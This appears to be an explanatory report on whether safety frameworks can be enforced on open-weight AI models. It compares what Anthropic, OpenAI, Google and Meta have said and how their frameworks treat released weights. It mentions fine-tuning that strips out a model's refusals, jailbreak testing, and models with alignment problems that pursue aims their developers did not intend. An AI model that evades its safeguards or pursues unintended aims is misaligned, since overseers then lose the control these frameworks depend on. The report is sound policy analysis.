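# Can safety frameworks be enforced on open-weight AI models? The claims of closed-model developers and the fairness of regulation

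## Open-weight models, hosted models and safety frameworks

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. A hosted model stays on servers run by its developer or a business partner, and users reach it over the internet. The best-known chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, run on hosted models. Since 2023, developers of both kinds have published safety frameworks, which set out how to test a model for severe risks and what safeguards it needs before release. Many of these rules assume that the developer still controls the model after release. Developers who publish the weights give up most of that control, so people disagree about how to regulate open-weight models.

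### Weights, and what a person can do with them

A large language model is essentially an enormous collection of numbers, as Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. During training, an algorithm processes vast amounts of text and adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers until the model predicts text well. The finished numbers are called weights (or "parameters", which means the same thing for most purposes), and they encode most of what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights file, the much smaller program that runs it and a powerful enough computer has a working copy of the model.

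A user of a hosted model never gets that file. The user types into an app, or writes software that sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the company's servers run the model and return the output. Because every request passes through those servers, the company can log it, check it, refuse it and tie it to an account. The company can also quickly replace the model or block a customer.

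A 2024 report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, describes how all of this changes once someone has downloaded the weights. They can customise the model in ways its developer never planned, usually with far less skill, money and computing power than it takes to train one from scratch. Some techniques need no new data: quantisation stores the weights as less precise numbers, pruning deletes some of them, and merging combines several models into one. People with the weights can also run the model on a private machine, which suits a hospital or bank that does not want to share its data. This also means the developer can no longer see what people do with the model.

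The developer also cannot take back the weights after releasing them. Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can remove a model from its site, but people who already have the weights can go on sharing them. The French company Mistral AI released one model, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a defining feature of the problem that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse the release.

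Open-weight models are free to download, but the largest are expensive to run. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, come to 1.56 terabytes, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that Muse Spark Open, a smaller model with 816 billion parameters, runs on two top-end Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. That setup is within reach of a small firm or a determined hobbyist, but not of everyone. Many users of the biggest open-weight models therefore rent computing power from a data centre, and NTIA noted that this affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests can work.

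### Open weights and open source

People often call open-weight models "open source", but for most of them the name is wrong. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from an organisation that campaigns for open source, includes a check of sixteen notable open releases, none of which met the data requirement.

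Lambert (2026), who builds fully open models himself, lists several in his lecture *Open Language Models*, including OLMo from the research institute Ai2 and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. He places NVIDIA's Nemotron models somewhere in the middle, because the company publishes much but not all of its training data. Missing data and code matter a great deal to a scientist who wants to reproduce a model or a buyer who wants to know what went into it. They matter less for enforcing safety rules, because the weights alone are enough to run and change a model.

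Weights also come with licences, some of them permissive. DeepSeek's models carry the MIT licence, which lets people use, modify and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice. The licence for Muse Spark Open is more restrictive. According to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), a company that earns more than $20 million a month and deploys the model in a product needs a separate agreement with Meta, and users must accept a policy on permitted uses. Such a policy is nominally a safety control, but a developer has trouble enforcing it against people it cannot see. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's earlier models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

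### Arrangements in between

A closed model sold through another company's cloud service is still a hosted model, although it doesn't fit the description neatly. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to other companies' models this way. The customer deals with the cloud company, whose machines run the model, and doesn't receive the weights. Who watches for misuse depends on how the two companies have divided the work, but someone is in a position to do it.

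An open-weight model on an outside company's servers looks much the same to the user, who sends requests and gets outputs back. Muse Spark Open was available on its first day through seven such services, including Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq. Outside hosting is a large part of the appeal for a developer with too few chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Krywko interviewed, describes it as a way to use computing capacity that other people have paid for. Each host can monitor and refuse requests, as a closed-model developer can. But the open-weight model's developer does not run these hosts, and a user who dislikes one host's rules can move to another or download the weights and run the model without a host.

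Developers can also restrict a release to people they have vetted. NTIA gives the example of releasing weights to approved researchers but not to the public. It also describes staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step so that problems can surface before the next step. A developer can end a vetted user's access to a hosted model at any time, but once weights are shared, the restriction holds only if every recipient keeps the file private. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and copies were circulating online by early March.

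### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a new and much smaller set of examples. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that its outputs become more like those examples. A few thousand good examples can be enough to change a model's tone, teach it a specialist task or improve its command of a language that was scarce in the original data. Developers use the same method to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning matters so much to the safety debate because a person who holds the weights can use it to remove those refusals and then pass the altered model on. Some companies also let customers fine-tune hosted models, but customers submit their examples through the company's API, so the company can inspect or reject them.

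In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a second model to produce similar answers. The second model picks up some of the first one's abilities at a fraction of the original cost. Because this requires only the first model's outputs, it also works on hosted models, so a company that keeps its weights perfectly secure can still lose part of what makes them valuable. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose 25 signatories include Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, asks policymakers to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful extraction and to address the latter with targeted rules.

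### Who releases what

In late 2026 the most capable models are hosted. Closed models held the first four places and open models the next four on an index of model ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which Mozilla reproduces as of 1 September. The gap has shrunk. Özcan and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate from the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Mozilla's report gives Epoch's more recent average as about four months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also puts the lag at "only several months".

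Anthropic is the clearest case of a closed-model developer because it offers its Claude models only as hosted services. OpenAI and Google also keep their strongest models, GPT and Gemini, on controlled servers, but they publish the weights of weaker models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma. Meta built its reputation in the field on the open-weight Llama series and now releases both open and closed models. In October 2026 it launched its most advanced model, Muse Wonder, as a closed product and within days published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open as the strongest American open-weight model by some margin, but still behind the best Chinese ones.

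Those Chinese models come mainly from Moonshot AI (Kimi); Z.AI, also known as Zhipu (GLM); DeepSeek; and Alibaba (Qwen). The main European open-weight developer is Mistral, and the American ones include NVIDIA and the start-ups Reflection and Thinking Machines. When Lambert wrote in mid-October, Reflection had announced its first model and Mistral its newest, but neither had yet released the weights. Moonshot published the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November 2026, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It also sells subscriptions and API access to its own models, so "open" and "closed" describe models better than companies.

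### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework begins with a list of severe harms that a model might make possible, usually help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. For each harm, the developer works out how a model could plausibly contribute and sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the risk becomes serious enough to require new protections. One of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025, for example, was the ability to give people with a basic technical background significant help with biological weapons.

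The developer then tests the model, ideally in a way that draws out its full capabilities, since a careless test will underestimate them. If the results come close to a threshold, the framework prescribes safeguards. Some limit what users can get from the model, and others protect the weights from theft. Finally, the developer either releases the model or holds it back until the safeguards are good enough.

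METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. The twelve varied considerably in strictness. All contained safeguards for deployment and eleven contained measures to secure the weights, but only nine set capability thresholds and only nine stated conditions for halting a release.

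Safety frameworks were voluntary at first. The earliest appeared in September 2023, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write one; four more joined later. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The European Union's Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, asks signatories for similar measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral among the signatories. Commitments that companies could once revise at will are becoming legal duties, so it matters much more whether every kind of developer can meet them.

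Part of a framework can apply to an open-weight model. Before Meta published Muse Spark Open, it tested the model under its own framework, gave it extra safety training because the weights would be public, and concluded that it met the thresholds for release. Frameworks are harder to apply after release. Tse and colleagues, who work at the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.AI, went through an existing framework stage by stage and found that many of its procedures assume a developer who can restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a release. Measures against theft are also hard to reconcile with open release, because a company that finds a model dangerous enough to need protection from thieves can hardly offer the same file to the public. The framework may therefore leave no way to publish such a model.

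This leaves the technical question of which parts of a safety framework anyone can still enforce after the weights are public. It also leaves a question about fairness, which is what regulators should do if the law turns these frameworks into duties and only the operator of a server can carry out some of them. Regulators could excuse open-weight developers from those duties, ask for something else in their place, or apply them to everyone and accept that some models will then stay closed.

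## What closed-model developers have said, and how their critics answered

Closed-model developers were warning governments about the loss of control over published weights by 2023, three years before the subject became a public dispute. Their exact words matter because a regulator told that safety rules are hard to enforce on open-weight models has reason to look for better methods, while one told that enforcement is impossible can do little except exempt those models or forbid them.

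### Testimony and comments in 2023 and 2024

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's view at a US Senate hearing on 25 July 2023 (*Senate Hearing 118-108*). He said that open source speeds up progress in most sciences and that the open models released so far carried fairly limited risks, but he was worried about where larger models were heading. He said a developer who controls a model can monitor its use, alter it, revoke a user's access and change what it will do, but after an uncontrolled release, "It's entirely out of your hands."

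He treated guardrails, the measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, as a separate matter. He said there might be ways to publish a model with guardrails that are harder to get around, but called this "a much harder problem" and urged the committee to challenge supporters of open release to solve it. He also suggested that large companies publishing very expensive models should have obligations "in a little bit of a different category". That comes close to asking for an asymmetric rule, which would treat open-weight and hosted models differently, though he did not say what the obligations should be.

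The other two witnesses, both academics, shared the worry of companies that sell hosted models and used stronger language. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal repeated his colleague Geoffrey Hinton's question: if nuclear bombs were software, would anyone allow open-source bombs? Stuart Russell of Berkeley compared releasing a dangerous model to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets, and said a warning on the packet would not free the seller from liability.

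In February 2024 NTIA asked for public comments while preparing its report to the president on open weights. It received 332, according to its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*. OpenAI and Google published their comments on 27 March.

OpenAI (2024) recounted that it had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. A year later it offered the much stronger GPT-3 only through an API, partly to earn money and partly because it could then adjust access if harmful uses appeared. Its best evidence was that it had more recently worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If those groups had had the weights, they could have run the models on their own machines without dealing with OpenAI. This safeguard depends on OpenAI hosting the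 models, and it protects people only as long as the hackers have no open model of similar quality.

OpenAI concluded that open-weight developers "may be unable to rely on system-level safeguards", because a malicious user who has the weights can often remove them. It still wanted every very expensive model, open or hosted, to undergo the same assessment of catastrophic risk, and cheaper ones to be exempt. It said that testing before an open release should cover the ways a hostile user could modify the model. If a model proved severely dangerous, OpenAI suggested strengthening society's defenses, for example by giving operators of critical infrastructure early access or by improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

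At the time, OpenAI's safety framework ruled out deploying any model whose risk stayed above "Medium" after safeguards. A developer applying that rule to an open release could count only the safeguards that users cannot remove, so the same model might be allowed as a hosted service but not as a download, a consequence OpenAI did not state.

Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) is the most detailed of these early statements and lists six ways open release adds to risk. Google says that revoking access to published weights is "difficult or impossible", that malicious fine-tuning is difficult to prevent, and that central safeguards such as output filters are harder to coordinate once a model runs on many platforms. The other three concern flaws that spread from one model to others built on it, abilities that people discover only after release, and the combined effect of many models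 in use together.

Google had just published the weights of its first Gemma models and explained how it had decided to do so. Because few safeguards are available after an open release, it held Gemma to a higher standard than its closed models, and its testers fine-tuned the model towards harmful behaviour to see how harmful a modified version could become. For some future models, it favoured "a strong presumption against making their weights openly available". It also suggested that developers might run their most capable models through an API for an extended period, without a major incident, before publishing the weights.

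That goes further than anything OpenAI wrote in its comment or Amodei told the Senate. But in a footnote, Google urged the Commerce Department to be cautious about restricting releases before there are precise definitions to base the restrictions on. Google also argued that responsibility for misuse should usually fall on the company closest to the end user, since the original developer of an open model cannot check what people do with it. Google thus used the loss of control to argue both for caution and for limiting the developer's liability.

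The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises comments from several others who were already suspicious of such arguments. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told NTIA to be wary of calls to treat open models differently, especially from AI companies that wanted protection from competition. The data company Databricks accepted open weights even for the most capable models and wanted regulators to focus on whoever puts a model to use. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton asked for policy based on marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds compared with closed ones.

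### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 turned this technical disagreement into a political fight. The model came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*). With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). Moonshot didn't publish the weights until 27 July, so much of the argument took place before the public could download the model.

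Parts of the US government had wanted to restrict Chinese models for some time. On 20 July the Axios reporter Maria Curi described several abandoned plans, which PPC Land, a marketing-industry news site, summarised a week later. The Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American access to them without a licence. The White House had considered an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared the effect on innovation stopped each plan. By July some of those officials had left, and Kimi K3 had strengthened the case for acting.

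One of Curi's sources also claimed that leading AI labs or their allies proposed a ban on open-source models to the administration every three to five months. This is the most damaging allegation in the dispute, but it rests on one unnamed person, and PPC Land's account of it names no company. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, made a similar charge publicly, writing on X that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

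### The open letter of 24 July

Technology companies responded with the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising it, while Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, credits NVIDIA, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the 25 names on the copy that NVIDIA hosts. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, after their absence had attracted attention, but Anthropic stayed off the list. PPC Land counted 77 signatories, and Willison put the number at 235 by 2 August.

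Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that start-ups and universities can build on an open-weight model without training their own, and that customers who hold the weights do not depend on one supplier. On safety, they concede the closed-model developers' central point. They write that a developer loses control of its weights by releasing them, and that it may struggle to find altered copies or undo the changes. They call these risks "real and distinct".

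The signatories argue that prohibition is the wrong response. Attackers already use advanced AI, they say, so defenders need models of similar ability to find weaknesses and rehearse attacks. Outsiders can find flaws in an open model and develop safeguards for it, whereas closed models can fail without anyone outside the company noticing, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories compare open models to open-source software, where wide inspection has often improved security.

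Google's 2024 comment shows a weakness in the comparison. A company can correct a flaw in a hosted model for all its users at once, but a flaw in an open-weight model can persist in every version that other people have built from it. A better version helps the users who install it, but an attacker can keep using the old one. The letter's case therefore depends on defenders gaining more from open weights than attackers do. The signatories cite cybersecurity as an example but give no measurements.

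The letter's signatories are also vague about regulation short of a ban. They approve of rigorous evaluation, want protections tied to demonstrated harms, and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They don't say whether a compulsory test before release would count as such a restriction. Companies with quite different views on testing could therefore sign the letter, which may help explain why Google and OpenAI did.

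### Amodei's post of 27 July

By then, Sacks and others had accused Anthropic of using safety as cover for its business, and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had criticised it too, as Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp*. Critics could also point to an awkward precedent. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* recounts how Anthropic and the White House disagreed over the seriousness of a security vulnerability, after which export controls forced the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, observed that Anthropic had then made the same case as the letter's signatories. Washington could cut off access to those models because they were hosted, but it could not do the same with Kimi K3 once people had downloaded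 it.

Amodei replied on Monday 27 July with *Our position on open-weights models*, published by Anthropic. He wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He argued that this danger does not depend on whether the weights are open, and that the worst case might be a model trained in secret for the Chinese army.

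His second concern was that people might use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models might have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thought open-weight models were potentially more dangerous than closed ones in this respect because guardrails are very difficult to apply to them, their use is very difficult to monitor, and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. According to PPC Land, a footnote cites the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, on how people can remove the safeguards and pass on copies that nobody can monitor.

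Even so, he saw no point in stopping American businesses from using open-weight models, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that such a ban would protect companies like his from competition, but denied that this had ever been his aim. He proposed instead keeping advanced chips from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, "open and closed". Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. The tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thought this was possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons.

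Amodei was less categorical than he had been before the Senate. He thought testing should determine whether open models carry more risk and whether developers can reduce it, and he pointed to research on modular training as one possible way to make open weights safer. He agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access and customer control, but rejected its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

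Amodei and the signatories were mostly talking about different dangers. In cybersecurity, a defender can use the same model as the attacker to find and fix a hole, sometimes within hours. Vaccines need factories and trials, and a language model does little to speed up the distribution of doses. The letter could therefore be right about software and Amodei right about viruses. Neither side gave evidence that would settle the balance between attack and defense across all uses.

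### Objections to Anthropic's position

Few critics produced evidence that Anthropic had ever asked for a ban on open-weight models. The more interesting objection was that its proposals would have the same effect. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, argued that advocating measures that amount to a ban is the same as advocating a ban. Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, accused Anthropic in his headline of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good.

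The strength of this objection depends on details that Amodei left out. Suppose a regulator tests two equally capable models, one hosted and one open-weight, for help with biological weapons. The hosted model's developer can point to filters, account checks and monitoring, while the open-weight model's developer can point only to what is built into the weights. If the regulator gives credit for the hosted safeguards, the hosted model may pass and the open-weight model may fail, even though the rule is worded identically for both. Amodei did not explain how a test would handle this or what should happen to an open model that fails. His post therefore supports his denial that he wants to ban a whole category, but it leaves room for a rule that keeps the most capable open models off the market.

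His other two measures, limits on chips and distillation, raise a milder version of the same problem. Neither mentions open weights, but both would fall hardest on Chinese companies, which publish most of the leading open-weight models.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya contends in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that controls operated by the vendor "constrain the compliant and inconvenience nobody else". It argues that these controls will not stop a state, an insider or a laboratory that runs a model with its refusals switched off, while lawyers and security staff lose tools they need. The firm uses open-weight models for privileged material that cannot leave its own systems. Its claim about vendor controls is too sweeping, because the hacking groups in OpenAI's 2024 comment worked for states and used hosted models until the company cut them off.

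Businesses that build on open models were more worried about the ban under discussion in Washington than about Anthropic's wording. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" in an interview that ChinaTechNews carried in *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). He stressed that those companies use open models from around the world, not only from China.

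By August, the quarrel with Sacks had widened to safety regulation in general. He accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation. That is a fair answer to the complaint about bureaucracy, but it doesn't address whether one set of tests can treat hosted and open-weight models alike.

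### OpenAI's position after it signed

OpenAI's stance was less clear, and press accounts of it conflict. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* describes the two companies as allies in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Yet OpenAI signed the letter, and its spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness". The spokesperson wanted a national framework under which the government could evaluate new models quickly and get the best tools to cyber defenders. Axios noted that OpenAI had not explained how open models would fit into this framework.

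The fullest statement came on 9 September from OpenAI's head of global affairs. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do. He wrote that these rules should apply to the few well-resourced laboratories that build the most capable systems, and that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He also confirmed OpenAI's support for the letter and said America needs both open and closed models. He argued that open models are useful in cybersecurity and for customers who must keep their data in-house, and that most of them compete on cost and control instead of raw ability.

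Lehane did not say whether anyone can enforce safety rules on open weights, but some of his proposals raise the question. He wanted developers to monitor their models for behaviour that violates human intent, and to demonstrate that they have effective safeguards. An open-weight developer can do this only during training and on its own servers. This limit hardly matters if most open models stay well behind the frontier, as Lehane assumes. But he also expected open models to approach the current frontier before long, and he did not say how the developer of such a model would meet these requirements.

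### Three claims about enforcement

People who discuss these statements often confuse three claims. The first is that no part of a safety framework can be enforced on an open-weight model. The second is that certain essential parts cannot be enforced but others can. The third and weakest is that enforcement is possible but harder. If the second claim is true, a regulator has to decide whether something else can replace the unenforceable parts.

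The table sorts the main statements by what each describes as impossible after release, what it describes as harder, and what developers are still expected to do.

| Statement | Impossible after release | Harder after release | Still expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei in the U.S. Senate record, 2023 | Monitoring use, revoking access, altering the model | Keeping guardrails in place | Testing and auditing |
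| OpenAI, 2024 | Cutting off hackers who run their own copy | Relying on safeguards around the model | The same risk assessment as for hosted models, with tests of hostile modification |
| Google, 2024 | Reversing the release | Preventing malicious fine-tuning, coordinating central safeguards | A higher bar in testing than for closed models |
| Open letter hosted by NVIDIA, 2026 | Controlling the released weights | Tracing or reversing modified versions | Evaluation and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) |
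| Amodei's post for Anthropic, 2026 | Withdrawing the weights | Applying guardrails, monitoring use | Mandatory tests for capable models, open and closed |
| Lehane, 2026 | No claim | No claim | Mandatory rules for the most capable developers |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each claimed that some controls are impossible after release and that others become harder. In the statements in the table, no developer claims that frameworks are entirely unenforceable on open models. That claim would be hard to reconcile with their other positions, since Amodei and OpenAI both asked for tests of open models before release, and Google described running such tests on Gemma. Testing is part of any framework, and it can be done while the weights are still private. Someone at one of these companies may have gone further elsewhere, but anyone who attributes the claim to them should be able to quote it.

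In 2023, Amodei said that a released model is entirely out of the developer's hands. He was referring to the controls he had just listed, and he went on to say that sturdier guardrails might be possible. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, a summary from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, includes the remark but omits the list and the qualification, which makes it seem to apply to every kind of safeguard. Axios similarly reported that Amodei argued that developers of open-weight models lose the ability to prevent misuse. In his post, he had called guardrails and monitoring very difficult, and used "cannot" only about withdrawing the weights.

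He had softened his language on monitoring since the hearing, when he told senators that a developer cannot monitor a model after release. The later wording is more accurate, since outside hosts can still watch for misuse on their own servers. The letter's signatories accept that released weights are beyond the developer's control, so the two sides do not really disagree about withdrawal. They still disagree about guardrails, where "very difficult" could mean anything from an added expense to a safeguard that a stranger can remove in an afternoon.

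## Which safety controls depend on hosting the model

Whether a safety control remains in place after a developer releases a model's weights depends on where the control operates. Developers apply some controls before release, build others into the weights and run the rest on a server. People use the word "enforce" for three different powers, which causes much of the confusion about these controls.

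### Three meanings of "enforce"

A developer enforces a safety framework on itself when it follows its own rules, for instance by delaying a launch until it has finished its tests. It can still do this if it plans to release the model openly, because it controls access until publication and can test the model for as long as it likes.

Hosting a model also does not guarantee that a company will keep its rules. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The company rewrote that policy in February 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates the company's own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations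 that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Outsiders have limited means of holding a closed-model developer to its framework. Anthropic commissions a review about once a year, but the reviewers check whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were safe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of GovAI, argues that Google still relies on internal judgement and doesn't explain who can block a release. OpenAI opened itself to more scrutiny in November 2026, when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. An open-weight developer could admit the same assessors, but they would have much less monitoring to examine.

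A developer can enforce rules on users by refusing a request, demanding proof of identity or closing an account. These powers require control of the machine that runs the model. Amodei told the Senate that a developer loses powers of this kind after an uncontrolled release.

A regulator can enforce the law on a developer by demanding documents, imposing fines or blocking a release, no matter who owns the server that runs the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties, names OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible for complying with California's Senate Bill 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited as responsible for complying with the EU's Code of Practice. A company that publishes weights also has a legal address, at least in its home country, and a regulator there can punish it for skipping a test. But the company has no way to monitor private copies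 of its model, so ordering it to do so would achieve nothing.

### Published weights and stolen weights

Companies that host their models discuss weights mainly as something that could be stolen. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, recommends strong protection for models that cross its capability thresholds, on the grounds that the release or unauthorised alteration of weights "may enable the removal of any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model". Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) said that access to the weights allows someone to remove "most safeguards". Neither document gives measurements, so "most" and "any" are statements of concern, not findings.

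The reasoning applies equally to publishing the weights, but Anthropic doesn't apply it there. Its policy has no clause on open release and treats weights only as something to protect from theft and tampering. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the company's products or by stealing the weights.

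Anthropic addresses that recommendation to every frontier developer, including those that publish weights. An open release gives everyone the access that the security measures are supposed to deny to thieves, although it is neither a use of a product nor a theft. A developer could therefore publish such a model and still make the argument only if the safeguards inside the weights could withstand deliberate attempts to remove them. At Anthropic's next threshold, which concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the argument must also cover well-funded groups that hold stolen or modified weights.

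OpenAI lists protections for "unreleased" weights, including encryption, access controls and approval by more than one person. By that wording, the protections no longer apply to published weights. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that draws mainly on the EU Code of Practice, also exempts a model from its security requirements if a more capable open-weight model is already on the market. A thief could download the more capable model instead. One developer's decision to publish its weights can therefore remove another developer's reason to guard its own.

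### Clauses that govern open release

OpenAI's framework never mentions open weights by name. Its closest reference is a clause under which the company chooses its safeguards "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". That could mean stricter requirements for an open release, because fewer safeguards remain afterwards, or looser ones, because some safeguards are impossible. The rest of the passage favours the stricter reading. OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless the company adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. The framework contains no exception for open weights, so an open release would have to reach the same level of safety with fewer safeguards available.

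One of OpenAI's four categories of risk is harmful manipulation, such as a campaign to influence an election. The company believes this risk may be best addressed by monitoring after release instead of by testing beforehand. Nobody can monitor private copies of an open-weight model for manipulation, and the framework offers no substitute. OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory, so its approach may change.

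Google leaves itself a way to publish a dangerous model. Before it releases a model that has crossed one of its misuse thresholds, safeguards must normally reduce the risk to an acceptable level and the weights must be secure. Google can waive the security condition if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". It has no such waiver for the safeguards condition, but it may consider what other public models can already do when it estimates the risk. If a competitor has published an equally capable model with weak safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release would add little risk. The security waiver also covers models that speed up AI research, for which Google recommends even tighter security.

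Under METR's much blunter template, a model that could guide non-experts towards a chemical or biological weapon capable of killing more than 100 people "would not be released with openly available weights". METR notes that the template doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. The part on cyberattacks has no such ban, but it requires the developer to check the identity of anyone who uses the model's advanced attack capabilities, watch for criminal use and ban offenders. Nobody can do these things for a downloaded copy, so this know-your-customer requirement rules out open release as effectively as an explicit ban.

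Meta is the only one of these companies that has published the weights of a near-frontier American model this year. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff state early in development whether they expect an internal, limited, closed or open release, which determines the tests they run. If Meta later opens a model it first released as closed, it must update its published safety report. In April 2026, Meta announced that its standards apply equally to open models, closed models and models offered through an API.

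Meta applies the same standards to open and closed models but assumes different attackers. For a closed model, its testers act as people who can only send prompts, including jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its training to refuse. For an open model, they also act as people who can retrain it. Before publishing weights, Meta gives the model extra training in dangerous subjects to estimate the most an altered copy could do.

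Meta's cybersecurity tests begin with simple hacking puzzles, and the model gets ten attempts at each. A model that solves fewer than 75 per cent in every category counts as "moderate or lower" risk. One that solves 75 per cent or more in any category counts provisionally as high risk, and Meta doesn't release it in that form until it has been cleared by harder tests, such as trying to break into a realistic company network. For an open release, the testers also run these tests on fine-tuned versions, so a model can pass as a hosted service and fail as a download.

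Meta's biological rules fit open release less well. The framework's example of an acceptable result is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80 per cent of the time on a test called BioTIER, and 40 per cent of the time under typical attacks. Refusal scores for the model Meta tested are poor evidence about a copy that someone has retrained to stop refusing, unless the attacks in the test include retraining. Meta may raise the 80 and 40 per cent thresholds when the form of release adds risk, but it sets no separate threshold for open weights.

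### The controls sorted by where they work

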